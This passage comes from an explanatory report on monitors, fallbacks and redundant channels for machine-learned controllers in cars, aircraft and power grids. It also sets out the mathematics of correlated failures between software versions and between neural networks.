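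The channels will sometimes disagree. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out the reasoning behind Mobileye's approach, distinguishes missed dangers from "ghosts", dangers that do not exist. Letting any sensor trigger the brakes, as in the earlier pedestrian-braking example, reduces misses but adds needless stops. With three sensors, needless stops become three times as likely, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. A majority vote reduces both errors but works only for yes-or-no questions, so it cannot settle where the lane is when three systems each draw it in a slightly different place.

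Mobileye addresses this with three systems, called the primary, guardian and fallback. The primary plans a path, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. The car follows that path if it is valid and the fallback's path if it is not.

Suppose each system fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The car then follows a bad path in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its path.
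- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its path, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian wrongly rejects its path and the fallback is wrong.

Adding up the probabilities gives 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote among three systems. If each system fails in one hour out of 1,000, the combination fails in about three hours out of a million. The combination fails only when two failures happen at once, so this result depends on the systems failing independently.

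The arrangement resembles Simplex, but in place of a simple, proven controller it has a fallback that Mobileye describes as a second self-driving system able to plan its own path. Once the guardian rejects the primary, the fallback has full authority, and in the basic scheme nothing checks its path.

The second channel also appears to be learned. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, argue against feeding all the sensors into one large network. They recommend instead "training of a system per each modality", meaning a separate one for cameras, radar and lidar. Mobileye's redundancy is therefore mainly between learned systems with different sensors, although it also uses different methods within each channel, such as detecting vehicles both by their appearance and by triangulation between cameras.

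The conventional part of the design is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of explicit formulas for safe distances and proper responses. Mobileye applies these formulas separately to each channel's picture of the road. They can stop the car from following a lorry too closely only if a channel has detected the lorry.

Mobileye estimates that engineers can validate each of its two channels separately with tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensors early. As with the earlier lidar brake, this reduction depends on the two channels failing independently. The company's explanations of the method do not include a measured miss rate for either channel. Mobileye (2024) reports that its new radar can detect pedestrians and cyclists at 315 metres, about 15 times the guaranteed range in the Perception Simplex simulation, but it does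 not state conditions under which detection is certain.

There is little evidence from customers' cars either. In its annual report for 2025, Mobileye listed Chauffeur, the version for private cars that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, as a future product. Drive, the driverless version, was still in development and testing. Mobileye had delivered more than 350,000 units of SuperVision, but that system relies mainly on cameras and requires the driver to watch the road, so its record provides little evidence about the radar and lidar channel.

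BMW uses a related design in its Personal Pilot L3. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a "comfort channel" that plans the drive using all the sensors together, and separate channels that check safety constraints using individual sensors. If the car violates two or more of these constraints, it switches to a safe fallback path. According to the paper, each channel must keep its original integrity level despite the redundancy. A channel that cannot act without another's vote does not qualify for ASIL decomposition.

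### NVIDIA's conventional stack in Mercedes cars

NVIDIA describes the second channel in its DRIVE AV driving software as conventional. According to the company, an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data into driving decisions, does the core driving, and a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. The Mercedes-Benz CLA and the new S-Class both use this combination.

A "classical" stack may still use machine learning, because engineers also apply the word to software with separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, even when some of these modules are neural networks. NVIDIA calls the second stack "safety-certified" and says that it includes perception, but its product description does not specify how that perception works or give a bound like kx + b from which an outsider could calculate a safe speed.

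The second stack's authority is also unclear. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani, the head of NVIDIA's automotive business, describes redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, and says the stack helps keep the car within safe boundaries. This suggests that it can limit or replace the network's commands. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as a separate part of the system. If that evaluator decides which stack drives, it is the monitor in Simplex terms, and a well-built conventional stack will not help when the evaluator leaves the wrong stack in control.

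The public evidence concerns the car as a whole or NVIDIA's development work. Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car-safety assessor, named the CLA its best performer of 2025 out of 49 models, based on both crash protection and features such as automatic emergency braking. The inspection company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process, and NVIDIA's operating system meets ASIL D standards. Another inspection company, TÜV Rheinland, assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems.

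None of these results measures the second stack separately. To measure its coverage, testers would have to make the end-to-end network fail on purpose, as Perception Simplex did, and count how often the second stack prevented a collision. The CLA's system also requires the driver to supervise, so the driver is a further backup.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so they cannot rely on a driver to take over. Waymo describes an onboard validation layer that checks the paths its learned driving system proposes. This layer is a monitor, so the car still needs a safe path to follow when a proposed one fails the check.

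The description does not specify whether Waymo's validation layer is learned. It could be a set of geometric rules or a network trained to score paths. Mobileye classes Waymo's approach as lidar-centred, so Waymo's cars have the kind of distance measurements that a check like Perception Simplex requires, but the validation layer may not use them independently. Crash statistics for the fleet cannot resolve these questions either, because they combine the effects of the driving system, the validation layer and whatever the car does after a rejection.

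## What have trials on aircraft and other machines shown?

To find out what a monitor and backup add, engineers have to make the main controller misbehave and record the result. Aircraft researchers have published several such trials, some on real aircraft. The switch to the backup generally worked for the faults they tried, but no trial was large enough to measure how often it would fail in service.

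### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The longest record comes from fighter aircraft, where a human pilot takes the place of the learned component. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) names flying into the ground as the leading cause of F-16 deaths. Pilots can become disoriented or pass out in hard turns. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

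Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* lists predicting the escape path as one of the system's steps. Like the run-time checks described earlier, the system therefore works out what its backup manoeuvre would achieve before the manoeuvre is needed.

The designers made it a priority not to impede the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up early would interfere with those flights. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. If it takes one second to roll level and then pulls up at 5 g, it loses about 235 metres during the recovery. A monitor that acts at 250 metres rarely interrupts the pilot, but it leaves a margin of only 15 metres, which the diving aircraft would descend through in 0.15 seconds.

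The system has saved lives, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. ASTM (2021) uses the system as a worked example in its run-time assurance standard, F3269. The saves are good evidence that a simple backup can rescue an aircraft in a real emergency. They are weaker evidence about aircraft flown by neural networks, because trained pilots seldom dive toward the ground and a poor network might do so far more often.

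NASA engineers later restructured the software to make it adaptable to any type of vehicle. On small drones, they combined it with a geofence (a virtual boundary) and a forced-landing system. With several monitors on board, they also had to decide when safety outranks the mission and when protecting people outranks saving the aircraft.

### A camera network that steers on the runway

Boeing's TaxiNet steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on the right wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A simple conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

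Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the line. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports tests of the network without a backup, in 30-second simulations that varied the starting position, the time of day and the clouds. In some runs the aircraft started up to 8 metres off the line and had to get within the limit in 10 seconds, then stay there.

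Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, then built a monitor and backup around the network. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three conventional ways of estimating the aircraft's distance from the line without the network:

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up measured velocity | First choice |
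| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | The other two are unavailable |

An inertial estimate soon drifts. A constant acceleration error of only 0.01 metres per second squared makes it wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 1.5 metres after about 17. The system therefore starts the inertial estimate from the best GPS or vision estimate.

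The backup can order the aircraft to slow down or halt. Halting is the safer order, but an aircraft stopped on a runway is a nuisance and possibly a hazard, so the engineers also wanted to avoid needless stops. Slowing down gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates and shortens the stopping distance. For example, an aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If it is pointing 5 degrees away from the line, it drifts another 2.2 metres sideways before it stops. From 5 metres per second, it drifts only about half a metre. Collins's software therefore checks where the aircraft would come to rest as well as where it is now.

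The engineers trained two networks on limited data so that they would perform badly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained the other only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitor intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. With the afternoon-trained network, it commanded the aircraft to slow or halt because of the aircraft's predicted distance from the line.

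Cofer gives no number of runs or interventions, so the demonstrations don't provide a measured success rate. The three position monitors respond to drift regardless of its cause, so a network that steered off the line because of rain or a bad software update would trigger the same response as one misled by bad lighting. The demonstrations don't show how often the monitors themselves would be wrong, for instance where GPS reception is poor and the paint has worn away.

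DARPA, the American military research agency, funded some of this work, and its *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes ground tests on a small test-bed aircraft. When the assurance software detected an obstacle, the aircraft steered around it. If the software detected that the camera view was noisy or obscured, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said the technology still needed important work before deployment, including better coverage of hazards.

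Two later taxiing studies were run only in simulation. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the camera images began to deteriorate 13 to 19 seconds into a run, for example because of darkness, and reached their worst within another 5 seconds. The researchers observed no safety violations when the fallback was available. However, they had set the system's guarantee at a 10% risk level, which would be of little use for an airliner even if every run went well.

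In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann added a second network that the monitor can switch to before using the conventional fallback. The first network performed better overall but was sensitive to dirt on certain parts of the lens. The second coped better with dirt, so the monitor switches to it when dirt appears on those parts.

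This keeps the aircraft moving, but the safety argument again depends partly on a learned component. The monitor relies on the second network because of its performance in earlier simulations, and that network could fail on kinds of dirt that nobody simulated. To stop the system from switching back and forth, one of the example rules also requires a blurred image to persist for 10 seconds before the system responds, and an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second covers 50 metres in that time.

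### Planning a way around another aircraft

Boeing researchers also trained a network to fly aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a planner that takes an aircraft around one other aircraft and back to its route. It learned by trial and error in about a million simulated encounters. The simulated aircraft could turn at up to 3 degrees per second and the real one, a Cessna Caravan, at up to 5, so the Caravan could follow any turn in the plan.

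The network resolved 98% of more than 10,000 simulated conflicts. In the other 2%, the aircraft could not return to its route while keeping a safe distance. The researchers concluded that the planner needs a safety layer on top. A second planner may not help much with those failures, however, because most of them began with the other aircraft so close that a conflict was probably unavoidable without an earlier alert.

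They demonstrated the planner on a Caravan in Washington State in 2021. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes the safety layer that Collins built for a demonstration with a test aircraft and an intruder:

1. An alert warns that the intruder may come too close.
2. The network and a backup planner each propose a route.
3. The assurance software predicts the intruder's path and the aircraft's path under each plan.
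4. A selector sends the autopilot the network's plan or the backup's, depending on whether the two aircraft would stay well clear of each other.

The test cases included different encounter angles, a moving storm and a network the engineers had deliberately made defective. Cofer does not give the number of runs, how often the selector chose the backup, or which cases took place in flight. The selector's check holds only if the intruder flies as predicted.

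Mathematical analysis then found faults in a collision-avoidance network that had already flown. Cofer and colleagues used Marabou, a program that checks whole ranges of inputs instead of single examples. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But with an oncoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance, the network could fail to turn away. It behaved as the researchers expected in only one of six standard encounters. The two aircraft had seldom been in such positions during training, and a flight test that did not include those positions would have missed the problem.

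### Learned agents in a fighter

The most demanding flights took place in the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight-control software. Learned agents began flying it in late 2022 under a DARPA programme, and in 2023 they flew mock dogfights against human pilots.

The aircraft's backup is a set of "safety trips" that predates the agents by decades. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the trips date back to the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, found that the situation still seems to worsen for a moment after a trip, then slowly improves. The school left the trips unchanged when it installed the agents, and rated every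 flight as low risk.

The agents had learned from billions of simulated fights. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the developers added one before the agents flew. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but some differences from simulation.

In the dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the safety pilots could disengage the agent at any time but never needed to. Kohler reports 21 test flights in the programme, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights began and adds that the pilots did not have to take over in those either. The Air Force has classified who won.

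Neither account gives the number of automatic trips, so it is unclear how often the monitor intervened. A pilot might never have reached for the switch because the agent stayed well inside every limit, or because the automatic trips disconnected it first.

Even if the 21 flights had been independent repeats of one experiment, a perfect record would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a pilot having to step in on as many as 13% of flights. They were not repeats, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, so the early flights are poor evidence about the later agents. The trips stayed the same, so experience with them does carry over from one agent to the next, which is the practical attraction of the design. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, credits the trips with letting its team update an agent and fly it again within hours.

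In further flights in April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept an airborne target 27 times in eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. A parallel programme tested new safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes the rules but gives no results for them.

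### A pilot who tried to break the limits

A safety trip ends the experiment, which is awkward for an aircraft that has to work close to its limits. Singletary and colleagues therefore built Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's command with the backup's and gives the backup more weight as the danger grows. The backup's share is

λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a constant and h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over now. If h falls below zero, the backup keeps full control. With β at 0.01 per foot, for example, the backup has a 5% share when the margin is 300 feet, 37% at 100 feet and 100% at zero.

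Jäger and colleagues objected to blending because the average of two safe commands can be dangerous. Guardrails addresses this by reducing the pilot's share of the command to zero at the edge of the recoverable region. A bad average can still carry the aircraft towards the edge, but there the backup has sole control and, if the model is right, keeps the aircraft inside the region.

For most limits, the backup is a level half-turn. Its radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, φ the bank angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at a geofence must start its turn at a distance of at least this radius plus the ground it covers while rolling into the bank.

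The researchers tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, with 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot took the place of an AI agent and tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, but Guardrails kept the aircraft between them.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 points as successes, although the aircraft slightly exceeded one kind of limit. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, Guardrails capped the commanded load at 4 g, but the measured load overshot by a fraction of a g. The equations behind the guarantee allow no overshoot, but they treat the aircraft as a single point, leave out the wind and simplify how the aircraft responds to a command. The overshoot was harmless here, but where a small excess would be dangerous, engineers would have to set the limit lower.

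A pilot deliberately trying to break a limit tests it hard, but does not fully stand in for a neural network, whose commands might change faster than a human hand can move. In an earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network controlled the X-62A, but only in simulation. The simulator drew on flight-test data, and the researchers prevented violations by tuning the safety controller's parameters. They used a different filter from the one that flew in September, so the two results together do not amount to a flight test of Guardrails with a neural network.

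### Drones, spacecraft and a power grid

Smaller aircraft let researchers collect more flight hours. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports about 80 hours of flight tests of a vision-based collision-avoidance system at two outdoor sites, after extensive trials in simulation with realistic camera images. That is a lot for a research project, but even 80 hours without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that failures happen less often than about once every 27 hours.

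Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of small drones for use over cities. The drones carried a safety layer that ran independently of an unassured autopilot. The layer assessed risk in flight and, if necessary, carried out a contingency plan, either automatically or through the pilot.

*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) also used drones, as stand-ins for spacecraft. Neural networks learned to inspect a spacecraft, with run-time assurance to keep them safe. Such a test exposes the software to real disturbances and delays at little cost, but it cannot show how the networks and run-time assurance would work with a spacecraft's own thrusters, sensors and computer.

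Outside transport, researchers have tried the idea on a microgrid, a small electricity network that can run on its own local generators and batteries. Like an aircraft, a microgrid needs a backup that can keep controlling it, because shutting it down would leave customers without power. In *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, the main controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The backup was a conventional controller that the researchers had proved safe, and the monitor used a barrier certificate to decide when to switch.

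The microgrid was a model running on RTDS, a real-time simulator that the power industry uses. The researchers attacked the neural controller to make it misbehave, but the system remained safe. It remained safe even when the monitor had only approximate equations for the grid, as long as the researchers knew how large the error could be.

They also measured how early the monitor acts, which the aircraft trials mostly did not. When the network was unsafe, the monitor took over on average only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred, so its safety did not come from intervening long before it had to. On a real grid, a late measurement or a slow switch could use up a margin that small, unless the engineers had included those delays in the model.

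## How much does a second channel help if both can fail on the same input?

In the earlier lidar-brake example, multiplying the two failure rates was valid only if the channels failed independently. A shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of a second channel. Suppose either channel can make the machine safe, and each fails on one demand in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act. If the failures are independent, the pair fails on 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ of demands, or one in 100 million. But if the second channel fails on half of the demands where the first fails, the pair fails on one demand in 20,000, which is half as often as one channel alone.

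Engineers do multiply the channels' failure probabilities in practice. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) describes discussions with engineers who were licensing a two-channel protection system that had to fail no more than once in a million demands. The engineers claimed a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for one channel and 10⁻² for the other, and multiplied them to get 10⁻⁶. They accepted that the failures might not be independent, but argued that both figures were pessimistic enough to make up for it. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this argument relies on pessimism about each channel to offset the optimism of assuming independence, without measuring either.

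### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification and the versions vote on each output. Its reliability figures depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

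Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

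Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Pairs of versions differed greatly in how often both failed on the same input. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from California, failed on every one of those inputs, so pairing them would have been no better than using version 8 alone. Version 6 failed 1,149 times and version 19 failed 264 times, but never on the same input. The separate failure rates did not predict which pairs would work.

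About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, since the specification was clear on both points.

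The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson conclude that a pair of versions may be less reliable than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts, but not that a second version is useless. Bloomfield and colleagues looked at this experiment and at a programming competition with thousands of entrants, and estimated the average gain from a second version at one or two orders of magnitude. If two programs each failed once in 10,000 demands and their failures were independent, the gain would be four orders of magnitude.

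Service records are encouraging but hard to interpret. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that the diverse software in Airbus flight-control systems has flown for a very long time, apparently without a critical failure. But Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, point out that each version may have been so good that the diversity was never needed.

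The main objection to N-version programming used to be its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again because language models write code cheaply. But lower cost doesn't reduce the faults that versions share, and versions written by one model may share more faults than the students' programs did.

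### Why separate work produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who never speak to each other can still produce programs that fail together. Imagine all the programs that competent people might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If two programs are random picks from this collection, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

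P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It cannot be negative, so on average the pair does no better than two channels that fail independently, and it does that well only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, that one program in ten fails on any given hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails at a rate of 0.001 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴. Two programs fail together at a rate of 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁵. This is 1,000 times the 10⁻⁸ we would get by multiplying the two programs' failure rates, even though the programmers worked separately. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on it too.

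Adding more programs and taking a majority vote does not help with inputs on which most programs fail. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a vote among three fails on it about 65% of the time.

The model assumes that all the programs come from the same collection. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two channels come from different ones, because their developers use deliberately different methods. Each channel then has its own difficulty function, and

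P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, both methods fail on the same input less often than they would if they failed independently.

The theoretical case for pairing a camera with a lidar is that different conditions make scenes hard for each. Suppose darkness makes one scene in 1,000 hard for the camera channel, fog makes one in 1,000 hard for the lidar channel, and each channel fails on a tenth of its hard scenes. If darkness and fog never coincide, the channels never fail together. If one dark scene in ten is also foggy, they fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times the rate for independent channels. To match the independent rate, only one dark scene in 1,000 could be foggy. Littlewood and Povyakalo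 doubt that an assessor could ever be certain that a particular pair has negative dependence, meaning that its channels fail together less often than independent channels would.

### What correlation does to the failure rate

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the dependence as a single number, the correlation ρ between the two channels' failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For two channels that each fail with probability p, the definition of correlation is

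ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Solving for the chance that both fail gives ρp(1 − p) + p². Because p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so

p_system ≈ ρp + p²

Dividing the probability that both channels fail by p, each channel's failure probability, gives the chance that one fails when the other has. This is about ρ + p, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. When p is small, a correlation of 0.6 therefore means that if one channel fails, the other has about a 60% chance of failing too.

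The table shows the result for channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands.

| Correlation | Chance that both fail | Improvement on one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻⁶ | about 100 times |
| 0.25 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 times |
| 0.6 | about 6 × 10⁻⁵ | less than 2 times |

A correlation that would look negligible in most fields removes almost all the benefit of a second channel. To keep most of the benefit, the correlation ρ has to be about as small as p. Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature.

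### How often neural networks make the same mistakes

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested pairs of small networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Two networks of the same type, differing only in numerical precision, had error rates of 1.60% and 1.51%. They gave the same wrong answer on 1.12% of the images, whereas if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.02%.

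Using a different type of network helped. The first network and a convolutional network with a 0.42% error rate gave the same wrong answer on 0.19% of the images. That is still nearly 30 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The first network, the weaker of the two, gave the same wrong answer on almost half of the images that the convolutional network got wrong, and a voter that compares their outputs would not detect any of these errors.

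Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters and on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They systematically varied whether the two networks in a pair shared the same training data, architecture or initialiser (the rule that sets the random starting weights).

| What differed between the two networks | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
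| Nothing but chance | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture and initialiser | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Training data, architecture and initialiser | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Across the eight combinations, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Only separate training data made much difference. This is a problem for companies that hope to get a dissimilar channel by giving a second team the same images and letting it choose its own design.

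The researchers also sorted the images by the networks' confidence. In the most confident eighth, the errors coincided almost perfectly, with a correlation of at least 0.99 even when everything differed. In the least confident eighth, the correlation was about 0.25. So a system that looks for shared errors by checking the networks' confidence would miss the worst of them. Some of these errors may come from mislabelled test images, since two networks that recognise such an image correctly will both be counted as wrong.

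Gottschalk and colleagues next tried to remove the correlation during training by penalising a network for repeating the other's mistakes. A mild penalty reduced the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's joint accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A severe penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but mainly because the networks made many more mistakes. Their average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

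Different views of the object worked better. In a toy version of a system with five sensors, each of five networks received a flattened view of three-dimensional digits rotated to a different angle. The average correlation was about 0.25 without any special training. By the formula, that would make a pair four times as good as one channel.

All these networks are small, and they were wrong on between 0.4% and about a third of the images, so the figures do not apply directly to road detectors that might fail once in 10,000 demands. Gottschalk and colleagues say that the toy sensors are also less physically diverse than a camera, a lidar and a radar. A real lidar does not need daylight, and a real radar can often detect objects through fog, so the correlation between their failures could be much lower. But it would have to be hundreds or thousands of times lower for multiplying the channels'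 failure rates to be a good approximation. Mobileye's case for testing its camera channel and its radar and lidar channel separately depends on that approximation.

Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers to base any claim about correlation on experimental data where possible, but add that retraining a network may make the data obsolete. If the old network detected the objects that the lidar misses and the new one does not, both channels now miss those objects, even if the network's average accuracy has improved.

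### The cost of proving a low correlation

In the most favourable case that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, showing directly that a car's perception is safe enough takes 1.5 trillion labelled images, which cost more than a trillion euros to label. Two channels that fail independently would need only about 52 million images in total, costing about 40 million euros. If the correlation between their failures is 0.01, they would need 37 billion images, costing nearly 29 billion euros.

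Developers who want to get by with less testing must therefore show that the correlation between the channels' failures is as small as p, the failure rate of one channel. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about z²/p² test inputs, where z depends on the confidence required. With p at 10⁻⁴ and 95% confidence, that is about 270 million inputs. Testing the pair as a whole for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million. The numbers are close because both tests depend on observing the same rare event, an input on which both channels fail.

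Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest a more modest approach. Instead of claiming independence, an assessor states a doubt d, the probability that the channels' failures are more dependent than independence would imply. In the worst case, the weaker channel then fails every time the better one does, so the pair is only as good as the better channel. If p_A is the failure probability of the better channel, the pair's is at most

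p_A p_B (1 − d) + p_A d

In the licensing case, where the channels have failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², a doubt of only 10% about whether they fail independently raises the bound on the probability of both failing to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times what the engineers claimed.

Testing the pair can then reduce the doubt. If the channels were at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, an assessor with a 10% doubt could accept a claim of 10⁻⁶ after 43,667 demands without a failure. An assessor with a 1% doubt would need only 1,055. Tests of this size are feasible for a reactor protection system, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assessor's initial opinion, and measurements like those on the image classifiers give little support for a doubt as low as 1% about two neural networks.

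### A channel simple enough to be perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system is software with about 100,000 lines of code, and it also checks its own hardware and manages its own redundancy. The secondary system does much less, is hardwired, and does not rely on software.

Nobody could plausibly claim that the primary system's software was free of faults. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that it was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The regulator later accepted once in 1,000, after a study showed that the risk would still be tolerable. The secondary system is so simple that it might have no design faults.

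Littlewood, who was involved in assessing the plant in the early 1990s, later worked out with Rushby how to use that possibility. They call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure from a design fault, however long it runs. Channel A is complex and fails on a demand with probability p_A. Channel B is simple and has a probability p_B of being imperfect. Their argument has four steps:

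1. The pair fails only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. The pair therefore fails no more often than A fails while B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands alike. Knowing which tells an engineer nothing about whether A will fail on this demand, so the probability is at most p_A × p_B.

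This multiplication is still valid when hard inputs make an imperfect B more likely to fail when A does, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

Littlewood and Rushby assumed a conventionally built channel A, but their argument doesn't depend on how it was built. Channel A could be a neural network, provided that tests on realistic demands give a credible value for p_A. They consider such testing feasible for values down to about 10⁻⁴. Channel B needs different evidence, such as formal proofs, thorough analysis and tests without a single failure. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for B. A single failure in the final tests would show that B is imperfect, and the developers would have to replace the whole channel.

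The two probabilities are an assessor's estimates, and a mistake at a higher level could make both of them wrong. For instance, an assessor who sees A fail may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, in which case B may be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for causes that affect both channels, which gives a bound of about

C + p_A p_B

Under British guidance for civil nuclear plants, assessors cannot claim less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes. With C at 10⁻⁵, p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If p_A and p_B both fall to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the bound only falls to about 10⁻⁵ because C makes up almost all of it.

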